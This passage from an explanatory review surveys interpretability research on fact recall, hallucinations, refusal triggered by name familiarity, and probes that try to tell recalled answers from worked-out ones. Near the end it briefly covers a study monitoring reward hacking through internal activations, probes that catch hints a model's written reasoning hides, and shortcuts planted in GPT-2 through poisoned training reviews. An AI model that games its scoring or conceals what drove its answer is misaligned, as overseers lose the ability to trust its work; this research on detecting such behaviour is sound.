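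Each layer of these models has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text. The MLP, short for multi-layer perceptron, works on one position at a time and can act as a store of facts. Both parts add their results to the hidden state:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention update + MLP update

Because the updates simply add up, researchers can remove one and see what changes. Geva and colleagues found that recall takes three steps:

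1. In the early layers, MLP updates enrich the hidden state at the last word of the subject with many facts about it.
2. Information about the relation moves to the last position in the text, where the model will predict the next word.
3. In the upper layers, attention draws on the enriched subject and picks out the attribute that fits the relation.

To see what the first step adds, they converted the subject's hidden state into scores for the words in the vocabulary, the way a model does after its final layer. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's highest-scoring words included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the upper-middle layers, nearly half of the 50 highest-scoring words for a subject also appeared in Wikipedia passages about it. Removing the early MLP updates cut that share by about 88%, while removing attention updates cut it by less than 30%.

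To study the later steps, the researchers blocked the last position from attending to particular words. Blocking the relation lowered the probability of the right answer by 35 to 45%. Blocking the subject lowered it by up to 60%, and this drop came at later layers. The relation therefore seems to reach the last position first and to act as a query on what the model has gathered about the subject. For 68% of the sentences, at least one of GPT-2's attention updates already had the final answer as its top word. That word had ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state, so the last step selects it from many candidates.

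A familiar association could cause an error at this point, because the enriched subject contains much related material, some of it only loosely relevant. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, GPT-2's top words included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". If the last step selected a word that was strongly linked to the subject but didn't fit the relation, the model would give a wrong answer through the same process that normally produces correct ones. Geva and colleagues looked only at correct answers, so their experiments don't show whether this happens.

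Models also differ in where they store facts. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early MLPs in GPT-style models but reports that Qwen models rely more on attention.

### How a familiar name switches off refusal

Developers train chat models to decline questions they can't answer. Whether a model declines depends partly on whether it recognizes the name in the question.

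Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used a sparse autoencoder to find this signal in Google's Gemma 2 models. A sparse autoencoder breaks a hidden state down into a small number of features, many of which match something a person can name. The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they left out the cases in between.

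Some features were active almost only on known entities and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four entity types. The main unknown-entity feature was active on famous names with small changes, such as "Michael Joordan" and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine".

When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-entity feature in the smaller Gemma model, the model declined to answer almost every question. Strengthening the known-entity feature made it invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had previously declined to discuss. The unknown-entity feature also affected recall. When it was strengthened, the last position drew less on the subject, even when the subject was famous.

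*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that promote a refusal seem to be active by default when a user asks a question. If the model recognizes a name in the question, known-answer features suppress them. The model answered "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked the same about Michael Batkin, it apologized and said it had no record of such a person. When the researchers activated the known-answer features in the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.

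This mechanism can fail because the model can recognize a name without knowing the requested fact. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in Karpathy's field that he did not write. Several known-entity features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who coauthored the study.

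The safeguard thus behaves rather like substitution, because it uses the familiarity of a name to judge whether the model can answer correctly. The two usually go together, so familiarity is a useful shortcut. It fails when a model has learned a lot about a person but has learned the fact in question poorly.

This account of the mechanism is incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. They also had to push the features far beyond their usual levels to change the answers. Activating the unknown-name features wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, so something else must also have supported that answer.

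Ferrando and colleagues found another relevant signal besides familiarity, a feature in a Gemma chat model that separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. It was also active on ordinary text about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. But they did not test it separately on wrong answers about familiar subjects, which are the ones most likely to get past the safeguard.

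### Wrong answers that depend on the subject

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know*, distinguished two kinds of hallucination, a plausible but false statement by a model. In their example, a model should complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Honolulu". "Chicago" would be an associated hallucination, a wrong answer driven by a strong learned link to Obama. "Tokyo" would be an unassociated hallucination, one that depends little on what the model has learned about him.

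The researchers had two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, complete sentences about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth, such as "The name of the father of Joe Biden is". They checked the answers against Wikidata, a public database of facts. They left out birthplaces because a place can be correct at several levels of detail, such as a city or a state.

To sort the wrong answers, Cheang and colleagues blocked attention from the last position to the person's name, much as Geva and colleagues had done. They then compared the model's next-word probabilities with and without the block. If the answer depends on the name, the probabilities should change a lot.

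They measured the change with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Let *P* be the probabilities before the block, *Q* those after it, and *M* the average of the two. The divergence is:

JSD = ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*)

The sums run over all possible next words. With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if no word has a nonzero probability in both.

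Suppose a model gives "Chicago" a probability of 80% before the block and 20% after it, and a single other word takes the rest. The average is 50% for each word, and the divergence is about 0.28. If the model gives "Tokyo" 30% before the block and 25% after it, the divergence is only about 0.002, because the name had little effect.

The cut-off was the average divergence for correct answers. Wrong answers above it counted as associated and the rest as unassociated, with these results:

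| Answers | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 | 7,655 |
| Total | 12,293 | 12,293 |

Inside the models, associated hallucinations looked very much like correct answers. The subject's hidden state was about as strong, and attention carried about as much information from it to the last position. For unassociated hallucinations, the subject's hidden state was weaker from the first layer on, and less information reached the last position.

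When the name contributes little, the hidden state depends mainly on the rest of the sentence, which is the same for every person. As a result, the hidden states behind unassociated hallucinations resembled one another. Cheang and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. By layer 25 of LLaMA, the average similarity was still about 0.5 among unassociated hallucinations, but had fallen to about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated hallucinations.

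Fame had opposite effects on the two kinds of error. Among the least-viewed people on Wikipedia, 94% of LLaMA's answers were unassociated hallucinations and 1% were associated. Among the most-viewed people, unassociated hallucinations were less common, but associated ones rose to 14% of answers. A model has to learn something about a person before it can form a misleading association.

### What detectors and refusal training miss

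Cheang and colleagues next tested whether existing methods could tell each kind of hallucination from correct answers. For the methods that look inside the model, they trained probes on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 hallucinations, then tested them on 200 new examples of each. They repeated this with five random selections of data. The average AUROCs for LLaMA were:

| What the detector uses | Associated hallucinations against correct answers | Unassociated hallucinations against correct answers |
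|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last position | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Hidden state of the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last position to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Answer probability was no better than chance at detecting associated hallucinations, so LLaMA assigned them about the same probability as its correct answers. Checking whether five answers to the same question agreed did only a little better, with an AUROC of 0.62. For Mistral, the best probe reached 0.63 on associated hallucinations and 0.92 on unassociated ones.

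The high scores for unassociated hallucinations don't require much self-knowledge. Page views alone reached 0.87 without any information from inside the model, so a probe may largely be detecting that the person is obscure.

The same division appeared when the researchers trained LLaMA to refuse. They gave it 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated hallucinations, with refusals as the new answers, and 1,000 questions it had answered correctly, with the answers unchanged. On new questions, the model refused:

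- 82% of those that had led to unassociated hallucinations
- 28% of those that had led to associated hallucinations
- 29.5% of those it had answered correctly

With 200 questions of each kind, the last two figures amount to 56 and 59 refusals. The model had learned to refuse when it lacked information about the person, but it treated associated hallucinations like correct answers. When trained on associated hallucinations instead, the model still refused only 33% of the questions that led to them and 23.5% of those that led to unassociated ones.

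The counts show what this would mean in practice. Suppose a developer had a perfect detector of unassociated hallucinations and withheld every answer it flagged. For LLaMA, this would leave:

12,293 − 7,381 = 4,912 answers
1,406 / 4,912 ≈ 29% wrong

The filter would be very useful, since about 71% of the original answers were wrong. But more than a quarter of the answers it kept would still be wrong, and the model would be as confident in them as in the right ones. The equivalent figure for Mistral is 28%.

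Adding the best probe for associated hallucinations would help somewhat. At its middle setting, the probe caught 60% of them but also flagged 32% of correct answers. If those rates held for all 4,912 answers, it would remove about 845 associated hallucinations and 1,125 correct answers. About 19% of the remaining answers would still be wrong.

These percentages depend on which questions are asked. The dataset contains many obscure people, so a product that mostly received questions about celebrities would have a different mix of errors.

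### Are associated hallucinations substitution?

Cheang and colleagues don't use Kahneman and Frederick's concept of substitution. Applying it to associated hallucinations is an interpretation of their results, and it fits some of the errors better than others.

Substitution fits the answer "Chicago" well. The city would be a good answer to an easier question, "Which city do people associate with Obama?" The association is strong enough for the model to produce "Chicago" readily, and the model's confidence doesn't indicate that it has answered the wrong question.

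But the blocking test shows only that an answer depended on the person's name, not that the answer would be right for some other question. If a model gives a wrong date of birth, it may have learned roughly when the person lived and guessed the rest, or it may have confused two people with similar names. Neither is clearly a case of answering an easier question.

Researchers could check this with existing data. When a model names the wrong father, they could look up whether that person is the subject's son, spouse or colleague. A high proportion of such answers would support the view that the model substituted an easier question. They could also ask each model the suspected easier question and see whether it gives the same answer, as in the matched pairs used for the bat-and-ball problem.

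Some unassociated hallucinations may be substitution too. A model that knows nothing about a person may complete "The name of the father of [person] is" with a common man's name, in effect answering the easier question of what fathers are often called. When Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku continue the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball", which answers the request "Name a sport". If these count as substitution, some forms of substitution are fairly easy to detect from hidden states.

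Some of the correct answers may not be skilled either. A strong association can lead to the right person by chance, just as the intuitive guess about Julie's grades can turn out to be right. The probes learned to separate right answers from wrong ones, so even a perfect score would not show that they could separate skilled answers from substituted ones.

### How far the results reach

Associated hallucinations resemble correct answers partly because of how Cheang and colleagues defined the groups. A wrong answer counted as associated only if blocking the name changed the probabilities more than it did for the average correct answer. The finding that attention carries a lot of information about the subject in these cases therefore follows almost directly from the definition. The probes' poor performance is more informative, because two answers can depend equally on a name and still involve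 different hidden states, which a probe could have detected.

The counts also depend on the cut-off, which is the average for correct answers. Many correct answers must fall below that average, so a wrong answer could depend on the subject as much as they do and still count as unassociated. With a lower cut-off, more of the errors would count as associated, and the 29% figure would rise.

The study covers only two models, with about seven and eight billion parameters, much smaller than today's leading models. A larger model would know more answers but would also have learned more associations about more people, so the balance between the two kinds of hallucination could shift either way. The two models in the study completed sentences about four kinds of fact, so the results don't cover longer answers or written reasoning.

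The best probe for associated hallucinations worked to some extent, with an AUROC of 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72), well above chance. This result is hard to reconcile with the 2025 version's claim that models "do not encode truthfulness in their hidden states". The version published in 2026, *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?*, claims only that internal states *mainly* reflect the recall of knowledge rather than truthfulness.

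### Evidence that hidden states do carry information about truth

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They tested four models of similar size on ten sets of questions and found that how well a probe works depends heavily on its position. The most useful hidden states are those at the words that give the answer, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". For the chat version of LLaMA-3-8B, a probe there separated right and wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.83 on trivia questions and 0.95 on mathematics. The models could write replies of any length, so not all of these were fast answers.

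These figures are compatible with Cheang and colleagues' results, because a score for all errors together can hide poor performance on one kind. Of LLaMA's hallucinations in their data, 84% were unassociated. If a single probe scored 0.93 on those and 0.69 on the associated ones, its overall AUROC would be:

0.84 × 0.93 + 0.16 × 0.69 ≈ 0.89

A developer who saw only the 0.89 would not know that the probe missed many of the errors about familiar subjects.

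Orgad and colleagues' own analysis of error types supports the same conclusion. They asked the model each trivia question 30 times and grouped the questions by the pattern of answers. Probes were good at recognizing questions that produced more than ten different answers (AUROC 0.84 to 0.90), but much worse at recognizing those where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time (0.59 to 0.67). One would expect a strong association to produce a stable wrong answer, although repetition alone doesn't prove that an association caused it.

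One of their results, on a test called Winobias, seems to conflict with this pattern. The model has to work out which of two people a pronoun refers to, and stereotypes about men's and women's jobs can lead it to pick the wrong person. Familiar associations cause these errors, yet the probe reached 0.93, while methods based on the model's probabilities or its own judgment of the answer reached at most 0.63.

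The probe may have detected the stereotype's influence on the answer, or it may have learned to recognize, from the job and the pronoun, sentences where the stereotype misleads. If the model usually follows the stereotype, it will mostly be wrong on those sentences, so recognizing them would help predict its errors. A probe trained on the end of the question, before the model had written anything, already scored 0.80. Probes trained on one task also rarely outperformed the model's output probabilities on another, except where the two tasks required similar skills. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several signals of truthfulness tied to particular skills, with no universal one.

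More recent comparisons differ on how much hidden states add to what an observer can learn from the output. *PARALLAX* (2026) reports that most detectors based on internal states perform near chance, but a few consistently do better. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the probabilities of the words in an answer gave an AUROC of only 0.54, while the best internal detector reached 0.73. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, combined many kinds of information from the output into one strong detector. Adding hidden states then raised the AUROC by only about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones. Hidden states can thus do much better than word probabilities alone but add little to a detector that makes fuller use of the output.

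Orgad and colleagues' best evidence for hidden knowledge comes from a different test, in which a model answered each question 30 times and the probe chose among its answers. Accuracy improved most on questions where the model showed no preference for the right answer. For some groups of these questions, including those where the model mostly gave the same wrong answer, accuracy was 30 to 40 percentage points higher than with the usual ways of choosing. The hidden states therefore contained information about which answer was right even when the model usually gave a different one. However, the method can help only if the right answer appears at least once among the 30, so it can't correct a model that says "Chicago" every time when the answer is "Honolulu".

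## Can a probe read whether an answer was recalled or worked out?

A probe that separates right answers from wrong ones will miss a substituted answer that happens to be right. To catch it, we would need a provenance probe, which uses the hidden state to identify the process that produced the answer. Such a probe would provide evidence about the second link, the traces a process leaves inside the model.

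To build such a probe, researchers need a model's hidden states and a true label for the process behind each answer. They can record hidden states from any open model, but the labels are hard to get. If a model answers "144" to "What is 12 × 12?", it may have recalled the answer from the times table or done the multiplication, and the text looks the same either way. Researchers can use a database such as Wikidata to check whether an answer is right, but no database lists the processes behind a model's answers.

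Most attempts so far have aimed at the difference between recall and reasoning, which is not the difference between skill and substitution:

| | Skilled | Substituted |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled | "Paris" for the capital of France | "Chicago" for Obama's birthplace |
| Worked out | "5 cents" for the ball, by solving the equation | "10 cents" for the ball, by subtracting $1 |

Even a perfect probe for recall would therefore not identify substitution. A probe for substitution would also need labels, and it would have the same problems.

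A probe trained on poor labels can itself learn to answer an easier question than the intended one. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026), a study of models that read diagrams, probes had to report the colour of node A from small patches of the image. They scored 100% on patches with coloured nodes by reporting whatever colour was there, whether or not it belonged to node A. Poor labels can also make a probe look better than it is. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that rule-of-thumb labels for correctness created an apparent signal in hidden states, and that the usual checks on new tasks did not expose it.

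### Labelling questions by what they seem to require

In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for one direction in the hidden states that separates questions requiring reasoning from those requiring memory. They studied small open models from four families, including LLaMA3-8B and Gemma2-9B, and recorded the hidden state at the last token of each question, just before the answer begins.

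They found the direction by taking a difference in means:

*r* = (mean hidden state for reasoning questions) − (mean hidden state for memory questions)

Hidden states of just two numbers are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose two reasoning questions give (4, 5) and (6, 7), and two memory questions give (1, 1) and (3, 3). The means are (5, 6) and (2, 2), so:

*r* = (5, 6) − (2, 2) = (3, 4)

Dividing *r* by its length, √(3² + 4²) = 5, gives (0.6, 0.8), a direction of length 1. A new question with the hidden state (4, 2) scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.0. The reasoning mean scores 7.8 and the memory mean 2.8, so the new question's score is closer to the memory mean's.

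Researchers can also use the direction to alter the computation. Adding half of *r* moves the new question to (5.5, 4) and raises its score to 6.5. To remove the direction altogether, they subtract the score times the direction:

(4, 2) − 4.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, −1.2)

The result scores 0.

Hong and colleagues labeled school mathematics problems as reasoning, and trivia and Chinese humanities exams as memory. For MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions from 14 subjects, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o score each question from 0 (pure recall) to 1 (reasoning in several steps) and labeled those above 0.5 as reasoning. GPT-4o's ranking of these questions agreed closely with their ranking along the direction, with a rank correlation (1 for identical orders) of 0.84 for LLaMA3-8B and 0.75 for Mistral-7B. Programming tasks, which plausibly need both memory and reasoning, fell near the boundary.

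Hong and colleagues then pushed hidden states towards the reasoning side on reasoning questions and towards the memory side on memory questions. The two largest gains were both for Gemma2-9B on MMLU-Pro, where accuracy rose from 29.2% to 44.7% on the reasoning part and from 37.5% to 50.1% on the memory part. The median gain across all 24 combinations of model and test was 2.2 percentage points. The researchers report no comparison with random directions of the same length, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on this particular direction. The models could also write up to 200 tokens, so not all of these were fast answers.

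A larger problem is that the labels describe what a question seems to require, not what the model did. "What is 12 × 12?" would count as reasoning even for a model that had memorized the times table. The instructions to GPT-4o also add 0.5 to the score if a question contains numerical values and another 0.3 for each calculation step, which ties the labels to the question's wording. A direction that only detected digits would correlate with such a score.

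*Structured but Silent* (2026) uses probes to predict which capabilities a request calls for. With Llama 3.1 8B, the probes got the full label right for 94% of ordinary requests but only 60% of 220 requests with misleading wording. A classifier that saw only the words fell from 83% to 39%. The probes therefore relied on more than the wording, though it clearly helped them.

One experiment by Hong and colleagues comes closer to testing whether an answer was recalled or worked out. GSM8K is a well-known set of school mathematics problems, and GSM-Symbolic consists of 5,000 new problems made by changing the numbers and other details in 100 of them. Pushing the models' hidden states away from the reasoning side lowered accuracy more on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, where a small push slightly raised it. The researchers suspect that the models had seen GSM8K in training and partly relied on memory.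 If so, some of the labels used to find the direction were wrong, because all of GSM8K had been labeled as reasoning.

They also examined 184 MMLU-Pro questions that LLaMA3-8B got wrong and whose hidden states lay on the opposite side from GPT-4o's label. One asked how fast a sound wave travels if its frequency is four times that of a wave with speed *v*. The model reasoned its way to *v*/4, although the speed of sound in air does not depend on frequency. After they pushed its hidden state towards memory, it correctly answered *v*. Pushing the hidden state for each question towards the labelled side raised accuracy on the set from 0 to 21%. But the model had answered every question in the set wrong, so changing its answers could only have raised the score.

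### When the dataset and the label coincide

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, set out to show how misleading such labels can be. They took 250 questions from each of three tests and labelled them by the kind of reasoning the test is meant to measure:

- LogiQA 2.0, for deduction (drawing conclusions that must follow)
- ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, for induction (generalizing from cases)
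- αNLI, for abduction (choosing the best explanation)

At layer 32 of 40 in Qwen3-14B, a linear probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. But the three tests also differ in vocabulary and format. For example, αNLI offers two answers, while the other two offer four. A probe trained to identify which test a question came from also scored 100%.

Sahoo and colleagues then used a regression to predict each hidden state from its source test, the number of options and the response length. They subtracted the prediction and trained a new probe on what was left. Its accuracy was about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They conclude that format accounts for the entire separation.

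That conclusion does not follow, because in this design the test and the type of reasoning coincide exactly. Suppose one number in the hidden state measured deduction, and was 9, 10 and 11 for three LogiQA questions and 1, 2 and 3 for three ARC questions. A regression on the test would predict each group's average, 10 or 2. Subtracting those predictions leaves −1, 0 and 1 in both groups, so a linear probe can no longer separate them. The regression removes a real signal of deduction along with any effect of format, so the result can't show which of the two the original probe had detected.

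Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their regression may remove genuine signal, and they leave a version that removes only option count and length to future work. Their results suggest that option count does not fully explain the probe's accuracy, since a probe limited to the two tests with four options was still nearly perfect. The study therefore demonstrates a confound, meaning that two possible causes always occur together. Sahoo and colleagues have to rely on two other experiments to show that the model has no separate signal for each type of reasoning.

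In the first, the researchers compared the model's written solutions with descriptions of the three types of reasoning. The closest description matched the intended type 42.5% of the time, which they considered barely above the 33.3% expected by chance. If all 750 solutions were compared, the standard error at chance is √(0.333 × 0.667 / 750), or about 1.7 percentage points, so the result is more than five standard errors above chance. The solutions did differ by type, though perhaps only in subject matter. Similarity to a short description is also a crude measure of how a model reasons.

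In the second experiment, the researchers pushed hidden states from one type of reasoning towards another on at most 15 questions that the model had got wrong. This corrected 40% of the answers, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions. Five of the random directions did at least as well, which gives:

*p* = (5 + 1) / (20 + 1) ≈ 0.29

With 20 random directions for comparison, *p* could not have fallen below 1/21 (about 0.048), even if the chosen direction had beaten them all. There were only 15 questions, so a single answer changes the score by nearly 7 points. An experiment this small could detect only a large effect, so its null result is weak evidence that there is no effect.

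The confound also weakens Hong and colleagues' results, since their mathematics problems and trivia questions come from different datasets. Their analysis within MMLU-Pro avoids it, but depends on GPT-4o's scoring rules. Researchers still infer how a model reached its answer from the type of task. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) interprets a pattern in hidden states as deliberation rather than recall partly because the pattern is stronger on reasoning tasks than on knowledge tasks. A better design would include several types of reasoning within one dataset, or train the probe on some datasets and test it on others.

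### Labels from the model's behaviour

Researchers can instead label an answer by what happens to it when they change the problem. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) does this for mathematics problems that models solve without writing any reasoning, using the logic of the matched pair. It uses both edits that change a problem's meaning and paraphrases that preserve it. A model that works out the answer should still get a paraphrased problem right, but a model that recalls the answer may not.

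*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) draws a distinction for simple facts that is close to the one between skilled and substituted answers. A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may retrieve her birthplace from memory, or may infer it from her Swedish-sounding name. The inference answers an easier question and happens to give the right answer.

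They collected examples of four processes for each of three models, GPT-2 XL and two versions of Llama 2:

- **Exact recall:** the model correctly and consistently completes a fact about a well-known subject, and neither the name nor the phrasing gives the answer away.
- **Heuristics:** the model consistently gives an answer that the name or the phrasing suggests, about a person who does not exist.
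- **Guesswork:** the model gives the right kind of answer, such as a city, but not consistently when the sentence is rephrased.
- **Ordinary text:** the model continues a sentence that does not call for a fact.

The invented people make the heuristic labels reliable, because a model cannot have learned a fact about someone who doesn't exist. To see how the processes differ inside the model, Saynova and colleagues used causal tracing. They scrambled the subject of the sentence, restored one internal state at a time and measured how much of the answer's probability returned. The middle layers at the last word of the subject mattered most for exact recall, while no single position was decisive for heuristics.

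A small neural network trained on these measurements identified the right process 72% to 78% of the time, depending on the model, while guessing would give 25%. But it may have relied partly on familiarity, because the heuristic examples all involve unknown names, the exact-recall examples all involve well-known subjects, and models represent that difference anyway. The labels also exclude the most interesting cases, in which either process could have produced the answer. For example, Astrid Lindgren is famous and has a Swedish-sounding name, so a correct "Sweden" could come from recall or from the heuristic.

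The same researchers also re-examined a widely used set of 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, and judged that 510 of these answers probably relied on heuristics. Geva and colleagues drew on the same set to study how models recall facts, so their results may average over several processes.

The most recent work on shortcuts takes its labels from changes in confidence. For *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) wrote 155 groups of physics problems. Each group contains four versions of one problem, which differ only in a detail that cannot affect the answer. In one group, a 2 kg object moves at 6 m/s in a laboratory with a floor area of 10, 20, 40 or 80 m². The object's kinetic energy is ½ × 2 × 6² = 36 joules in every version, and an algebra program confirmed that the floor area does not enter the formula.

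For each group, the researchers measured how far the irrelevant detail lowered the probability of the right answer:

sensitivity = largest value of [ln *p*(right answer, first version) − ln *p*(right answer, other version)]

Qwen2.5-7B gave the right energy in all four versions, but its sensitivity was 1.03, which means the probability had fallen to *e*^−1.03, or about 36% of its original value. A measure of this kind can show that a detail influenced the model even when every answer is right, which a correctness label would miss.

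The researchers called a group sensitive if the value reached 0.5. By that standard, 50% of the 140 groups they labelled were sensitive for Qwen and 23% for Llama-3.1-8B, but only 25 groups were sensitive for both. The largest effects came from irrelevant numbers close to the answer. When a problem whose answer was 6.928 also included an unrelated 6.9 in the same unit, the probability of the right answer fell by a factor of more than 20,000.

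Mishra and colleagues then trained a linear probe to predict sensitivity from Qwen's hidden state before it answered. They tested it on groups it had not seen:

| Predictor of sensitivity | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe for sensitivity | 0.760 |
| Probe for whether the model's answer is correct | 0.766 |
| Spread of the model's next-token probabilities | 0.727 |
| Words of the problem | 0.651 |

The hidden state clearly carries some information about sensitivity. But a probe trained on correctness predicted sensitivity equally well, so much of the signal may reflect how hard the problem is. The AUROC was still 0.738 after removing the part of the signal that correctness explains. The advantage over the next-token probabilities was too small to establish with 135 groups. On whole branches of physics that the probe had not seen, its performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of probes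 trained on shuffled labels (*p* = 0.37).

They also switched off four attention heads, which are units that work side by side within a layer's attention, in layer 16 of Qwen. This removed the sensitivity on 20 strongly affected groups, and one head accounted for almost all of the effect. Random changes of equal size did almost nothing, and accuracy on 40 other groups hardly changed. The same procedure had no reliable effect in Llama or in a DeepSeek model.

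This is good evidence that an irrelevant number influenced Qwen's fast answers through an identifiable part of the model. It doesn't show that Qwen substituted a different question, because a model that calculates ½*mv*² has still answered the question asked, even if the floor area slightly shifts its result.

### Labels from the training data

Another approach is to find the training documents behind an answer. The ideal experiment would remove one document, retrain the model and see how the answer's probability changes, but nobody can afford to do that for millions of documents. Influence functions estimate the result instead:

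influence of a document = −∇*f* · *H*⁻¹ · ∇*L*

Here ∇*L* describes how the model's error on the document changes with the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and ∇*f* describes how the answer's log-probability changes with them. *H*⁻¹ corrects for how strongly the rest of the training data constrains the parameters. A positive result means that training on the document made the answer more likely.

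Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this method to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on the answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. Then they looked for the answer in the 500 most influential documents for each question:

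| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

For mathematics, the influential documents tended to show a method, such as formulas or code for calculating the slope of a line between two points. A document that influenced one slope question usually influenced the others, even though the numbers differed, whereas the models mostly relied on different documents for each factual question. The sample contained the answer to a reasoning step for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, but the documents containing those answers were not among the 500 most influential. The models seem to have learned a procedure rather than a list of answers.

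The models wrote out their reasoning on the mathematical questions, so the result does not show that fast answers come from a learned procedure. The 5 million documents were also a small sample of the training data. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models could have relied on rare documents outside that sample, though they consider this unlikely.

In principle, influence functions could provide labels for substitution. If documents about Obama's career in Chicago had the most influence on a wrong answer about his birthplace, that would be evidence that the model had answered a different question. But ranking the full training data for a single question takes about as much computation as training the model did. Even with a sample of the data, Ruis and colleagues could handle only about 80 questions, while probes usually need hundreds or thousands of labelled answers.

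Searching for matching text takes much less computation. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool that takes about 4.5 seconds to find word-for-word matches between a response and the model's entire training data, about 4.6 trillion tokens. In one example, a model correctly solved a math competition problem, and the tool found one step of the calculation, the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, word for word in the training data.

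That match doesn't show that the model recalled the step, because a model that calculated it would also have written 210. Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the output. The tool can also miss a real source. In tests on code, *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming variables broke longer passages into short, common fragments, so the true source no longer ranked first. The method suits fast answers especially poorly, because an answer like "10 cents" appears in a great many documents and the tool is designed to favour long, unusual passages.

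### Planted shortcuts

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by building the shortcut into the model themselves. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, trained GPT-2 to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. In about 0.3% of the roughly 25,000 training reviews, they inserted the name of one actor into positive reviews or of another into negative ones. They then tested the model on the same reviews with different names:

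| True verdict of the review | Accuracy with original name | Accuracy with misleading name |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84% | 54% |
| Negative | 70% | 33% |

A few dozen examples were enough to teach the model the shortcut. To find out how it worked, the researchers swapped internal states between runs with different actor names. Early layers added information to the hidden state at the actor's name, and a few attention heads in late layers turned that information directly into a verdict. Switching off those heads cut the average accuracy loss from 30 percentage points to 6 and had little effect on reviews with their original names.

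The table also shows that a planted shortcut isn't enough to label each answer. The model still judged 54% of positive reviews correctly when they contained the misleading name, so the shortcut did not determine those verdicts. To label a single answer, researchers have to change the name and see whether the verdict changes.

*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) labels whole models instead of individual answers. It studies reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored instead of doing the task well. The researchers trained one version of each model only on examples of reward hacking and another on no such examples. They fitted a classifier to the two versions' internal states and applied it to versions trained on mixtures. The classifier could succeed by detecting which version produced the states, much as a probe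 can detect which test a question comes from.

A hint in the question can serve as a temporary shortcut. In *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026), probes could recover which answer a hint had suggested, even when the model's written reasoning never mentioned the hint. The hidden state therefore contained the hint, but the model could still have reached its answer independently. The study also looks for signs that the hint determined the answer, which is the harder problem and the one that matters for identifying how the model reached its answer.

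Researchers could also plant a complete substituted question, which is more complex than an actor's name or a hint. They could train a model on texts about invented people that give the birthplace of half of them and only the place of work of the other half, then ask where each person was born. If the model named the place of work whenever it had never seen a birthplace, the researchers would know which answers were substituted. They could also decide that all the invented people were born where they work, which would make every answer correct. If the texts also mentioned everyone equally often, a probe that still separated the two groups could not be relying on correctness or familiarity.

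## Does a model know more about its own correctness than another model does?

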